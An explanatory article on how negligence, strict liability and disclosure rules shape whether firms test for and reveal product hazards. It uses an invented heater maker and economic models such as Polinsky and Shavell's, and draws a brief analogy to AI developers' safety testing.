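# Disclosing or concealing known risks: what firms and AI developers do with hazard findings under different liability rules

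## What can a firm do when it discovers a hazard, and what does the law ask of it?

Firms usually learn about the dangers of their products before anyone else does, because they run the tests and read the complaints. Hazard information is what a firm knows, from tests, complaints, incidents or research, about the harm its product can cause. Disclosure means passing this information to buyers, victims, a regulator or the public. Concealment means keeping a known hazard from people who would act on it, by silence or by misleading statements. Liability law, the rules on who pays for an injury, affects which option seems cheaper to a firm and how hard it looks for hazards.

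Halden, an invented company, makes portable electric heaters, and tens of thousands of them are already in people's homes. An engineer testing returned units finds that the thermostat switch sometimes sticks. The heater then keeps running, and after some hours it can set fire to a nearby curtain. Nobody outside the company knows about the switch, and nobody has reported a fire yet.

Halden has four options. It can warn people by writing to owners, putting notices in shops or telling a regulator. It can fix the fault by fitting a better switch in new heaters and recalling or repairing those already sold. It can stay silent and keep selling. Or it can stop investigating by cancelling the tests on returned units, so that nobody learns how often the switch sticks or whether the newer model has the same fault.

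In practice, firms combine these options. Halden might quietly fit the better switch to new heaters and say nothing to the owners of old ones, which makes the product line safer but still conceals the hazard from the people in most danger. Owners can't tell a firm that stays silent from one that stops looking for hazards, because neither warns them. But the silent firm has a test report in its files, while the firm that stopped looking has little or nothing. A company that trains AI models has the same four options when it finds a dangerous capability in its own tests.

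### Negligence, strict liability and the duty to warn

If a Halden heater burns down a flat, the people it harms can sue in tort, the branch of law that compensates for wrongful injury. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges made most of it, so almost all the answers below vary somewhat from state to state.

A defendant is liable in negligence only for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed them a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused them an injury the law recognises (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Tort Law*, 2023). In cases against manufacturers, the dispute is generally about the breach. California's standard jury instruction (Justia, *CACI No. 1221. Negligence*, 2003) tells jurors to balance what the company knew or should have known about the likelihood and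 severity of harm against the burden of taking safety measures. That balance weighs against Halden, because its sticking switch may burn down a home and a cheap part would fix it.

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm it caused, however careful it was. In a product case, the injured person must still show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. The classic American statement of this rule is section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges, issued in 1965. Most states have since adopted the rule. Under section 402A, a seller is liable even if it "exercised all possible care". CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open legal casebook, reprints the section.

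American courts seldom apply the rule in that pure form, however, and commonly reduce an award when the victim was also careless. According to Justia's *Liability Rules in Principle*, courts in the 75 largest counties reduced about 16 percent of all tort trial awards for this reason in 1996, by an average of 43 percent.

The duty to warn requires a maker to tell users of dangers that it knows or should know about, and it can continue after the sale. The duty does not fit neatly into either negligence or strict liability, and the kinds of defect a product can have help explain why. The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement, which courts widely follow on this, recognises three: manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings.

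A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design. Suppose Halden specified a well-designed switch, but the supplier delivered one week's batch with bent contacts. Halden would usually be strictly liable for the resulting fires, even if its quality checks were excellent.

A design defect is present in every unit, because each unit is built as its maker intended. Suppose the switch meets Halden's specification, but the specification is wrong for a part so close to the heating element. Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, describe negligence as the main liability rule for such claims. The 1998 Restatement sets a similar standard without using the word. Under it, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and its omission leaves the product not reasonably safe. States differ on the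 test. New Hampshire's courts do not require the injured person to produce an alternative design. California's courts call the claim strict liability and treat a design as defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if the design's risks outweighed its benefits.

The last kind of defect is a missing or inadequate warning. The heater may be well made and sensibly designed, but the leaflet doesn't mention that the switch can stick when the heater runs from an extension lead. Daughety and Reinganum again give negligence as the usual rule. Some states call their rule strict liability, but most of them still consider what the maker could have known, which would be irrelevant in a manufacturing-defect case. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the California Supreme Court reasoned that no one can warn of something unknowable. It held that a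 maker must have actual or constructive knowledge of a risk before it can be strictly liable for failing to warn. The court noted that most states agreed and that a minority, including Hawaii, did not.

The California judges disagreed about whether it matters if a failure to warn is judged under negligence or strict liability. The majority gave the example of a manufacturer that reasonably decides not to warn because its own tests contradict other scientists' findings. That manufacturer might escape liability under negligence, but it would lose under strict liability, because the danger was known to science and users had a right to choose for themselves. Justice Mosk, writing separately, thought the distinction often made little practical difference, since under either rule an injured person recovers only if the manufacturer knew or should have known of the danger. He seems to be right about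 a firm like Halden, whose own engineer found the fault. The two rules give different results mainly where the evidence is in dispute.

A warning also gives a firm only limited protection from liability. The same court observed that if any warning automatically ended liability, makers could protect themselves with warnings so broad that they were useless. A letter warning owners about a batch of defective switches does not fix the switches, so a claim for a manufacturing defect survives.

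### What the firm knew, and when

A firm has actual knowledge of a hazard when it knows about it, as Halden does from its engineer's test. It has constructive knowledge when the law treats it as knowing because a reasonable firm would have found out. In *Feldman v Lederle*, a suit over a drug that discoloured a child's teeth, New Jersey's highest court held that drug makers must warn of dangers they know of, or should have known of from reasonably obtainable knowledge.

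Under the doctrine of constructive knowledge, a firm that stops looking for hazards can still be held responsible for those it should have known about. In most states, according to the law-journal article *Who Knew?*, the test of whether a danger was knowable is whether experts in the field already knew of it. That helps a plaintiff little when the fault is peculiar to Halden's own heater, which no outside expert has examined. Justia's *Failures to Warn Supporting Products Liability Legal Claims* explains that courts also consider the steps a reasonable manufacturer would have taken in developing and testing the product, and that a maker that skipped those steps cannot plead ignorance if they would probably have revealed the risk. But without a test report like Halden's to read to the jury, a plaintiff suing a company that cancelled its tests has to persuade jurors of what those tests would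 have shown.

Actual knowledge can also cost a firm more than constructive knowledge because it may expose the firm to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation for the victim's loss to punish and deter.

The law judges a product and its warnings as of the time of sale, so dates matter. Suppose that Halden began selling the heater in January 2024, that the engineer ran her test in March 2025, and that fires broke out in two homes that November. One family bought its heater in June 2025. Halden already had the report and put no warning in the box, so it has little defense. The other family bought in June 2024, when nobody at Halden knew of the fault. That family can complain of a missing warning at the time of sale only if a reasonable maker would have found the fault by then. If an engineering journal had described the same switch sticking in 2023, Halden had constructive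 knowledge before its first sale, and failure-to-warn claims could cover every heater it sold without a warning. Lawyers in these suits therefore fight over memos, minutes and the dates on them. Only a manufacturing defect claim avoids this dispute, because liability there does not depend on what the maker knew.

The family that bought in 2024 can also argue that Halden should have written to them after March 2025. Section 10 of the 1998 Restatement makes a seller liable for failing to warn after the sale if a reasonable person in its position would have warned. In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire set out the conditions. The seller must know, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk. It must be able to identify the people to warn and to assume that they don't know about the danger. A warning must be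 able to reach them in a form they can act on, and the risk must be great enough to justify the burden of sending it. Courts had begun to recognize this duty relatively recently when the Institute published the section. By 2012 the judge could cite decisions applying it under the law of Maine, Massachusetts, Iowa, New York, Utah and other states.

One letter was important evidence in that suit. Textron, a golf-car maker, sold one of its cars to a dealer in 2001. In July 2003, a lawyer for the family of a person who had died in a fall from the back of a different Textron car wrote to the company and asked for a warning to be placed there. According to the parties suing Textron, its assistant general counsel asked for more details but apparently passed nothing on inside the company. In July 2006, Roderick Jenks fell from the back of the car sold in 2001 and was seriously injured. Because the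 letter came after the sale, it could not show what Textron knew in 2001, but it bore heavily on what a reasonable seller would have done in the three years before Jenks's fall. The judge allowed Jenks's side to present its evidence of a continuing duty to a jury.

### Whether silence lasts

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. In federal courts, Rule 26 in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* lets a party demand any nonprivileged information that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Halden's test report would plainly qualify. A judge may, for good cause, order the parties to keep commercial information confidential, so a report given to the victim's lawyers may never become public.

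Privilege keeps certain communications, such as requests for legal advice, out of discovery. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court extended it to what employees at any level tell the company's lawyers so that the company can get legal advice. McGuireWoods still calls this standard widely accepted in *Upjohn’s Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025). Privilege protects the communication but not the underlying facts, so Halden may withhold the engineer's email to its lawyer but cannot refuse to reveal that the switch stuck.

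### Who hears of the hazard, and who gets hurt

Whether a firm gains or loses by disclosing a hazard depends heavily on who learns of it and who could be hurt. The effects of each liability rule also depend on these two factors.

Prospective buyers can walk away or insist on a lower price, so Halden loses sales by telling them. Existing owners have already paid, but a warning lets them unplug the heater immediately. People the heater has injured may learn that they have grounds to sue. A regulator can investigate and press for a recall, and in some industries a statute requires firms to report hazards to one. But a confidential report doesn't protect a household using the heater until the agency acts on it. A public warning reaches everyone, which is sometimes a drawback, since a lock maker that announces exactly how its lock fails also informs burglars.

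Victims also differ in whether they bought the product. Some are third parties, such as the family in the flat upstairs when the heater catches fire. American law protects both groups. The Congressional Research Service, in *Products Liability* (2014), describes the field as covering injury to a buyer or a third party, and section 402A applies even where the injured user bought nothing from the seller. But third parties have no purchase to withhold. Daughety and Reinganum point out that when victims are customers, the market can shift the cost of harm as well as the lawsuit can, because a customer who understands the danger will pay less. The neighbours upstairs paid nothing, so the danger to them reduces Halden's sales only if its customers care about them.

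The line between the two groups can be hard to draw. Daughety and Reinganum cite the legal scholars Goldberg and Zipursky on the smoker whose family breathes the smoke at home. The family did not buy the cigarettes, but they are not obviously strangers to the sale either. With Halden's heaters, it is similarly hard to classify a buyer's children, or a tenant whose landlord chose the heater because it was cheap.

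## Why would a firm reveal a danger when nothing forces it to?

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, argued that firms will sometimes tell buyers the truth about their products even when no law requires it. A firm with a safe product gains by proving it to buyers. Once the safest firms have done so, buyers think worse of those that have kept quiet, which gives the next safest firm a reason to disclose too. Economists call this process unravelling.

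Suppose Halden competes with three rivals, Ashby, Bell and Corwin. A heater that never caught fire would be worth $100 to a buyer, and a fire would cost the buyer $10,000 after any compensation. A well-informed buyer will therefore pay $10 less for a heater with a fault that starts one fire per 1,000 heaters.

| Maker | Fires per 1,000 heaters | Buyer's expected loss | Worth to an informed buyer |
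|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 0 | $0 | $100 |
| Bell | 1 | $10 | $90 |
| Corwin | 5 | $50 | $50 |
| Halden | 6 | $60 | $40 |

Each maker has tested its heater and knows its own rate. Buyers know the four rates but not which brand has which. If all four makers keep quiet, buyers will pay the average, $70, for any of the heaters.

Ashby can do better by showing buyers its test results and charging $100. Buyers then know that the other three heaters are worth $60 on average. Bell won't accept $60 for a heater worth $90, so it publishes too. The remaining two are worth $45 on average, so Corwin gains $5 by publishing. Only Halden is now silent, and buyers can tell from its rivals' results that it has the worst heater, so they pay $40.

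The argument holds only if buyers know that every maker has tested its heaters, makers can prove their results at no cost, and buyers notice when a maker is silent and draw the right conclusion.

### When silence pays

Proof usually costs money. In 1982, Boyan Jovanovic analyzed sellers who know their own quality but must pay to disclose it to buyers. Suppose a certificate from an independent laboratory adds $15 to the cost of each heater. Ashby and Bell still buy certificates, and Bell keeps $75 per heater after paying for them. Corwin would keep only $35, so it stays silent. Buyers cannot tell a Corwin from a Halden, so they pay $45 for either, which is $5 more than a Halden is worth.

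Sometimes a firm can't prove how safe its heater is, however much it spends. Halden can then print "one fire per 1,000 heaters" on its box as easily as Bell can. Unless the risk of a lawsuit deters Halden from lying, buyers have no reason to believe the claim on either box, and all four heaters sell for $70 again, which hurts the safe makers most.

Buyers may also be unsure whether a silent firm knows anything. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, analysed this problem in 1985 for managers who may or may not hold news that investors want. In the heater market, suppose many makers are spread evenly over the four fire rates, half of those at each rate have never run the tests, and proof is again free. Out of every eight makers, four have nothing to reveal, and their heaters are worth $70 on average. The two tested makers with bad results can stay silent too, which lowers the average value of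 a silent maker's heater to about $62. A tested firm with Halden's results therefore earns $22 more per heater by saying nothing. Polinsky and Shavell later added the choice of whether to test at all.

If buyers assume that a silent firm sells an ordinary heater worth $70, neither Corwin nor Halden has any reason to disclose its results, even when proof is free and everyone knows the firms have run the tests.

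### Signalling safety through the price

Most models of disclosure assume that a safe product costs as much to make as a dangerous one. Daughety and Reinganum (2006), in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, dropped that assumption, so buyers can learn about safety from the price. In their model, a single firm knows whether its product is safe or dangerous. If it is safe, the firm can pay for independent proof or set a price that a dangerous firm would not want to copy.

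In an invented example, a safe heater costs $30 to build and causes an average of $10 in fire losses, while a dangerous one costs $20 and causes an average of $30. The most any buyer would pay for a risk-free heater is $130, and each $1 increase in price loses one sale.

Suppose first that the firm pays nothing for fires its heaters cause. If buyers could see that its heater was safe, the firm would charge $75 and sell 45 heaters. They can't see it, and a dangerous firm would charge $75 too. So the safe firm raises its price to $100 and sells only 20. A dangerous firm wouldn't copy that price, because its heaters cost less to build, so it would lose more profit on each missed sale.

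If the firm pays 90 percent of all fire losses, the safe heater becomes cheaper to sell than the dangerous one once liability is included, so buyers can tell from a low price that a heater is safe.

| | Firm pays for no losses | Firm pays 90% of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost per safe heater | $30 | $39 |
| Full cost per dangerous heater | $20 | $47 |
| Safe firm's price if buyers could see its safety | $75 | $84 |
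| Price that signals safety | $100 | $79 |
| Safe firm's profit if buyers could see its safety | $2,025 | $2,025 |
| Safe firm's profit when it signals by price | $1,400 | $2,000 |

Without liability, a certificate is worth up to $625 to the safe firm. It would be worth another $812.50 to buyers, who would get more heaters at a lower price, but the firm ignores their gain. If the certificate costs $1,000, the firm will keep its high price instead of buying one, even though buyers and firm together would gain from disclosure. Daughety and Reinganum found that, in general, a firm that bears little liability discloses too little, and this is the only case in their model where compulsory disclosure can help.

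The shortfall also weakens the incentive to make safer products. In the example, the safe firm earns $1,400 when it signals its safety through its price, while a dangerous firm earns $1,600 even when buyers know it is dangerous, so a firm deciding which heater to develop would choose the dangerous one. If the law made both kinds of firm buy the $1,000 certificate, the safe firm would earn $1,025 and the dangerous one $600.

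With heavy liability, the certificate is worth only $25 to the safe firm, and buyers are better off without it, since proof would let the firm raise its price back to $84. Daughety and Reinganum concluded that any disclosure to buyers in this situation lowers total welfare, even when it is free. The result supports relying on lawsuits instead of disclosure only if liability actually reaches the firm, and they noted that many victims never sue, causation is hard to prove, and some laws cap damages. Each of these moves the market back toward the first column.

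The model also requires buyers who can infer a product's safety from its price. When Daughety and Reinganum added a few naive optimists, who believe an undisclosed product is safe whatever its price, both the safe firm and the dangerous firm earned more. The dangerous firm profits directly from the optimists, so it has less to gain from copying the safe firm. The safe firm can then set a price closer to the one it prefers, which gives it less reason to pay for proof of safety. The dangerous firm would not disclose even if disclosure were free. Naive pessimists, by contrast, assume an undisclosed product is dangerous, which makes the safe firm more eager to disclose.

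### How people read silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in a laboratory whether people infer bad news from silence. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver then had to act on whatever the sender had shown. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who kept quiet, so hiding bad news worked.

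That result held when players did not get repeated feedback, and heater owners are in much the same position. A household buys a heater every few years, and even with Halden's fault 994 heaters in 1,000 never start a fire, so owners have almost no chance to learn what a silent maker was hiding.

Los Angeles County provides evidence from a real market. Its inspectors had scored restaurant hygiene for years, but customers did not see the results. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and from January 1998 inspectors gave each restaurant a card showing a grade of A, B or C, or the score itself if it was below 70 out of 100. Some cities in the county made owners display the card immediately, while others let owners choose for a time whether to display it.

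Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared compulsory and voluntary display of hygiene grade cards using inspection and tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Afterward, where display was compulsory, revenue rose 5.7 percent at A-grade restaurants and 0.7 percent at B-grade restaurants, and fell about 1 percent at C-grade restaurants. Where display was voluntary, revenue rose 3.3 percent at A-grade restaurants, and Jin and Leslie could not statistically distinguish the change at lower-graded restaurants from that gain.

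The B and C restaurants did not fall behind, although they should have if customers had taken a missing card to mean a bad grade. Jin and Leslie suggested that press coverage had stressed the compulsory rule, so customers probably thought a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection. Owners with poor grades could therefore pass for owners who had no grade yet, which is Dye's problem in practice.

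Restaurant hygiene scores are more encouraging evidence for voluntary disclosure. They rose by 4.4 points where restaurants had to display their grades and by 3.25 points where display was voluntary, which might mean that unravelling could produce most of the improvement without compulsion. Jin and Leslie did not treat this as strong evidence either way, because owners in the voluntary cities may have been preparing for a rule they expected soon. Some of the rise also came from generous marking. Scores bunched at exactly 90, the lowest A, which suggests that inspectors overlooked a violation or two for restaurants just short of it.

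Jin and Leslie's best-known claim, that compulsory restaurant hygiene grade cards cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20 percent, has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards were introduced, so admissions were already falling from a peak. Applying the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading also produced the same apparent effect.

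In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) reported that the fall was still pronounced compared with central and northern California, but insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They proposed that the Los Angeles rule might have influenced neighbouring areas. That is possible, but a region-wide outbreak is a simpler explanation. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which are the ones relevant to unravelling.

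Voluntary labeling of salad dressing came closer to the theory. Nutrition labels were optional for American food makers until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act required them on most products. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios 2000) used labels and supermarket scanner data from before and after the change. While labeling was voluntary, every low-fat dressing carried a label, as Grossman and Milgrom would predict for the best products, but most of the fattier ones did not.

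The unravelling stopped before it reached the fattiest dressings. Mathios found that fat content still varied widely among the unlabelled dressings, and that the fattiest of them lost a significant share of their sales once the law required labels. Buyers who had already inferred the worst from a missing label would have had no reason to switch. Printing a label was cheap and credible, so cost and lack of proof don't explain the missing labels very well. Buyers seem to have been too trusting, or not to have been thinking about fat at all.

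A later study of compulsory warning labels on food, *Identifying Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Behavior*, offers similar evidence. The labels reduced demand for breakfast cereals but had inconclusive effects on chocolates and cookies. This pattern is consistent with labels affecting demand when they contain information buyers did not expect, since most people already know that chocolate is fattening.

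### Hazards that buyers cannot check or do not bear

Restaurants and salad dressings are favourable cases for voluntary disclosure because an inspector can look inside a kitchen and a laboratory can measure the fat in a bottle. Even so, Los Angeles restaurants did not advertise their hygiene scores before the county gave them a standard card, although they were free to do so. A sticking switch is harder to check. The fault may appear only after months of use, and a buyer comparing heaters in a shop cannot tell whether Ashby tested for it or merely says it did. If Ashby cannot prove that its heater is safe, unravelling does not start.

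If the fires damage only the flat upstairs and buyers don't care about the neighbours, Ashby earns nothing extra by proving that its heater is safe, and Halden loses nothing by staying silent. Free, perfect certificates would not change this. The price would not reveal anything useful either, since a firm has no reason to signal safety to customers who will not pay for it. Daughety and Reinganum's model does not cover this case, because it includes only harm to buyers.

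A landlord who owns the whole building would bear the damage upstairs, so he would pay more for an Ashby heater and want to know why Halden had not published its tests. A tenant buying a heater for one room probably would not ask.

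## Does the choice between negligence and strict liability change what a firm reveals to buyers?

In theory, the choice affects what a firm reveals because it determines who pays when a careful firm's product hurts a buyer. Under negligence the buyer bears the loss and wants to know how large it might be, while under strict liability the firm pays, so a buyer who expects full compensation has little reason to ask. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models this difference. Firms in the model also decide whether to test their products, so it covers firms that choose not to look for risks as well as firms that don't disclose what they find.

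### Why a firm with bad news can hide

Each firm in the model makes a different product and at first doesn't know its harm, h, the average loss that one unit causes. Everyone knows how h is distributed across products, and so its average, E(h). A firm can learn its own h by paying a testing cost, k, which varies from firm to firm. It can then prove the figure to buyers for free, for instance by publishing results that a reputable outsider has checked. Buyers can't see h, k, or whether the firm has tested.

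Suppose for now that firms are never liable. A buyer wants at most one unit and buys it if it is worth at least the price plus the harm the buyer expects. The firm's profit, π, therefore falls as buyers expect more harm.

If the law makes firms disclose to buyers whatever they find, silence can only mean that a firm never tested, and buyers assume the average harm, E(h). The value of testing to the firm is the difference between its average profit across all possible results and its profit when buyers assume the average:

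E(π(h)) − π(E(h))

Polinsky and Shavell prove that a firm's gain from learning h, before the cost of testing, is always positive, because the firm can then set its price to match h. The firm tests if the cost of testing, k, is no larger than this gain.

When disclosure is voluntary, buyers must estimate how harmful a product is if its maker discloses nothing. Polinsky and Shavell write this expected harm as E(h|N). A firm that has tested its product and found harm h will disclose the result if h is below E(h|N), because this makes buyers more willing to buy. If h is at or above E(h|N), the firm does better to stay silent.

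The belief also has to be correct on average. Some silent firms never tested, and their products cause the average harm. The rest tested and got results at least as bad as buyers assume. If q is the share of silent firms that never tested, then

E(h|N) = q × E(h) + (1 − q) × E(h | h ≥ E(h|N))

The last term is the average harm among products at least as dangerous as buyers assume. The share q depends on what firms do. If T is the share of firms that test and F is the chance that a test finds harm below E(h|N), then

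q = (1 − T) / [(1 − T) + T × (1 − F)]

The belief appears on both sides because it determines which firms hide their results and, by affecting profits, how many firms test. Polinsky and Shavell show that at least one belief always satisfies the condition, and there may be several.

The harm buyers expect from a silent firm's product, E(h|N), is always higher than the average harm, E(h), because some silent firms are hiding bad results. But other silent firms have not tested their products, which keeps E(h|N) below the harm of the worst products, so a firm with a bad result can gain by staying silent, as in Dye's model. The untested firms lose sales because buyers suspect them, and they would like to prove their ignorance, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no auditor could certify that a firm knows nothing. They admit that this assumption is hard to reconcile with a disclosure law, which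 works only if the state can find out what firms know, but they reply that the state can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath.

### A worked example

In an example from Polinsky and Shavell's appendix, a product costs nothing to make and is worth $5 to 90 percent of buyers and $7 to the other 10 percent. Its harm has an 80 percent chance of being $4 and a 20 percent chance of being $6, so the average is $4.40. Profits and testing costs below are per potential buyer.

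Suppose first that firms must disclose their test results. An untested firm can charge $0.60 and sell to everyone, or charge $2.60 and sell only to the 10 percent of buyers who value the product at $7. It earns $0.60 the first way and $0.26 the second, so it charges $0.60. A firm that finds harm of $4 charges $1, sells to everyone and earns $1. A firm that finds harm of $6 also charges $1, but it sells only to the 10 percent and earns $0.10. On average a tested firm earns $0.82, so testing is worth $0.22.

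Now suppose that firms may stay silent, and that half of them can test for $0.20 while the rest would have to pay $1. Only the firms that can test for $0.20 do so. Of every 100 firms, 50 have no result, 40 publish a harm of $4, and 10 find a harm of $6 and keep quiet. Buyers therefore expect a harm of $4.67 from a silent firm, which sells to everyone at $0.33. A firm that hides a harm of $6 earns $0.33 instead of the $0.10 it would earn by disclosing it. Before the cost of testing, a tested firm earns $0.87 on average and an untested one $0.33, so testing is worth $0.53, which is more than $0.20 but less than $1.

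Testing is thus worth 31 cents more when firms may keep silent. About 5 cents of that comes from being able to conceal a bad result. The other 27 cents (the figures are rounded) comes from buyers' suspicion, which cuts an untested firm's profit from $0.60 to $0.33. A firm would pay $0.40 to test if silence were allowed, but not if disclosure were compulsory.

The extra incentive has no benefit in this example, because the same firms test under either regime. But when disclosure is voluntary, some buyers pay for a product with a harm of $6 that is worth only $5 to them. Polinsky and Shavell measure social welfare as the value buyers get from the product, minus harm, production costs and testing costs. Welfare is $0.79 per potential buyer when disclosure is compulsory and $0.70 when it is voluntary.

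If the odds are reversed, the ranking also reverses, and voluntary disclosure produces higher welfare than compulsory disclosure. When harm is $4 a quarter of the time and $6 the rest, it averages $5.50, and buyers who value the product at $5 won't buy an untested one. With compulsory disclosure, testing is worth $0.175, less than the cheapest test costs, so nobody tests and welfare is $0.15. With voluntary disclosure, testing is worth about $0.22, so firms with cheap tests run them. Some find that their product is the safer kind, publish the result and sell to everyone. Welfare rises to about $0.16, even though firms with bad results say nothing.

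Joseph Farrell in 1986 and Shavell in 1994 had already observed that firms test more when they may keep the results to themselves. Polinsky and Shavell added that the benefit of the extra testing can outweigh the harm from concealment, but they could not find a simple condition for when it does. This example shows that voluntary disclosure can be better than mandatory disclosure, but the gain is only about a cent, and the example is not evidence that voluntary disclosure is usually better.

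A government that could dictate how much firms test could avoid the trade-off by requiring both testing and disclosure. Existing rules do this only in part. American bicycle makers must test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but need not test whether the smoke is poisonous.

### What changes when firms are liable

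Polinsky and Shavell suppose that courts applying a negligence rule require the level of care that minimises the total cost of precautions and expected harm. Meeting that standard is cheaper for a firm than paying for accidents, so every firm meets it and none is liable. Buyers then bear whatever harm remains, as they do without liability, so the example applies unchanged and either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better.

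Under strict liability, what buyers believe about the harm doesn't affect what they will pay, because the firm will compensate them. Ten percent will pay $7 and the rest will pay $5. An untested firm expects to pay $4.40 per unit in compensation, so it charges $5 and earns $0.60. A firm that knows the harm is $4 also charges $5 and earns $1. A firm that knows the harm is $6 would lose money at $5, so it charges $7, sells only to the 10 percent, and earns an average of $0.10 per potential buyer. Disclosing what it knows doesn't change the firm's profit in any of these cases.

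| Per potential buyer | Negligence, firms must disclose | Negligence, firms may stay silent | Strict liability, either disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of an untested firm | $0.60 | $0.33 | $0.60 |
| Profit if the firm knows harm is $4 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Profit if the firm knows harm is $6 | $0.10 | $0.33 | $0.10 |
| Value of testing to the firm | $0.22 | $0.53 | $0.22 |
| Social welfare | $0.79 | $0.70 | $0.79 |

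Strict liability removes the firm's reward for hiding bad news, but it does not make the firm disclose it. Instead, the price deters the buyers whom disclosure would have deterred. Buyers who value the product at $5 don't buy the dangerous version because it costs $7, though they never learn why it costs that much.

Strict liability is not always the better rule. With the odds reversed, testing is again worth $0.175 to a strictly liable firm, so no firm tests and welfare is $0.15, slightly less than under negligence with voluntary disclosure.

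The model also leaves out the cost of lawsuits. Daughety and Reinganum, in their survey of products liability theory, count both sides' legal costs against strict liability and show that when buyers know as much as the firm, those costs make it worse than no liability. In the table, strict liability beats negligence with silence by 9 cents per potential buyer. Legal costs of about 10 cents per unit sold, just over 2 percent of the average harm, would erase that advantage. Compulsory disclosure under negligence reaches the same $0.79 as strict liability without the lawsuits, if the state can enforce it cheaply.

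Strict liability has the advantage that it doesn't depend on buyers interpreting silence correctly. The $0.33 in the table assumes that they do. If they took every silent product for an average one, as many players did in the laboratory experiment on disclosure, a firm hiding a harm of $6 would earn $0.60 under negligence but still $0.10 under strict liability. Daughety and Reinganum credit Polinsky and Rogerson with identifying an exception. When sellers have market power and buyers overrate safety, negligence can be the better rule, because overconfidence leads buyers to buy more when monopoly prices would otherwise make them buy too little.

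### When buyers can protect themselves

The result that disclosure doesn't matter under strict liability holds only if buyers can't do anything useful with the information, but they often can. For example, someone who knows that a heater's switch sticks can unplug it at night.

Suppose that users can cut the harm from $6 to $4 by taking a precaution that costs them $0.75 in trouble, and that nobody would think of it without a warning. A strictly liable firm that stays silent earns $0.10, as before. If it warns, buyers will pay $0.75 less because of the trouble. The firm sells to everyone at $4.25, pays out $4 per unit and earns $0.25, so it warns. Under negligence, the firm also earns $0.25 if it warns, but it earns $0.33 if it stays silent, so it does not warn.

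The liability rule does change what firms tell buyers. Polinsky and Shavell explain that a strictly liable firm pays for harm directly and for the burden of users' precautions through a lower price, so it wants users to take exactly the precautions that are worth taking. Under negligence, firms also gain something from telling users how to be careful, but not enough to make them reveal the worst results.

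The argument also requires courts to refuse or reduce compensation for people who ignore a reasonable warning. Otherwise, users could expect full compensation whatever happened and wouldn't bother to unplug the heater, so a firm would gain nothing by warning them. American courts commonly reduce awards to careless victims, so the law is fairly close to the model on this point.

### Victims who are not buyers, or who never recover

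In the model, only buyers suffer harm. Suppose instead that all the harm falls on neighbours. Under negligence, buyers will pay $5 whether the harm is $4 or $6, and the careful firm owes no damages, so it earns $5 either way. Testing is then worth nothing to it under either disclosure rule. Under strict liability, the firm must pay the neighbours, so the last column of the table is unchanged, including the $0.22 value of testing. The choice between negligence and strict liability therefore matters more when the harm falls on bystanders.

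Daughety and Reinganum describe a related argument from another article by Polinsky and Shavell, who held that the law should make firms pay only for harm to third parties, because buyers already pay less for products that may harm them. That holds when buyers are as well informed as the firm. But in the example, when a firm stays silent about a harm of $6, buyers deduct only $4.67 from what they will pay.

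The model also assumes that every victim recovers in full under strict liability. In practice many never sue. If the firm pays for only one loss in ten, buyers again bear most of the harm and care about the test results. An untested firm then charges $0.80. A firm hiding a harm of $6 can charge the same, pay out $0.60 per unit and earn $0.20, which is twice what it would earn by disclosing. If the firm pays for half the losses, hiding the harm at the untested firm's price loses money, because that price is $2.67 and the firm would pay out $3 per unit. Charging more would reveal to buyers that its product is dangerous.

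In this example, hiding the risk is profitable only when the firm expects to bear less than about 18 percent of the losses. Strict liability can therefore still discourage hiding when enforcement is patchy, as long as the firm's expected share stays above that threshold. Below it, strict liability works much like negligence. The 18 percent figure applies only to this example.

Incomplete recovery also affects testing. Lee studied harm that nobody can know about until some buyers have suffered it, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*. A seller who is strictly liable for that harm and pays ordinary compensation has a reason to test too much in secret, so that it can drop or repair a harmful product before the public detects the problem. It also has a reason to test too little, because a whistleblower might leak a bad result. Neither motive exists in Polinsky and Shavell's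 model, where victims recover regardless of what the public finds out. Lee concluded that strict liability could produce the best outcome only with punitive damages tailored to the circumstances, and that immunity for unknowable harm would be a simpler solution. That conclusion depends on courts being able to tell which harms were unknowable, and a firm's secret tests would be the best evidence of this.

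### When courts misjudge care

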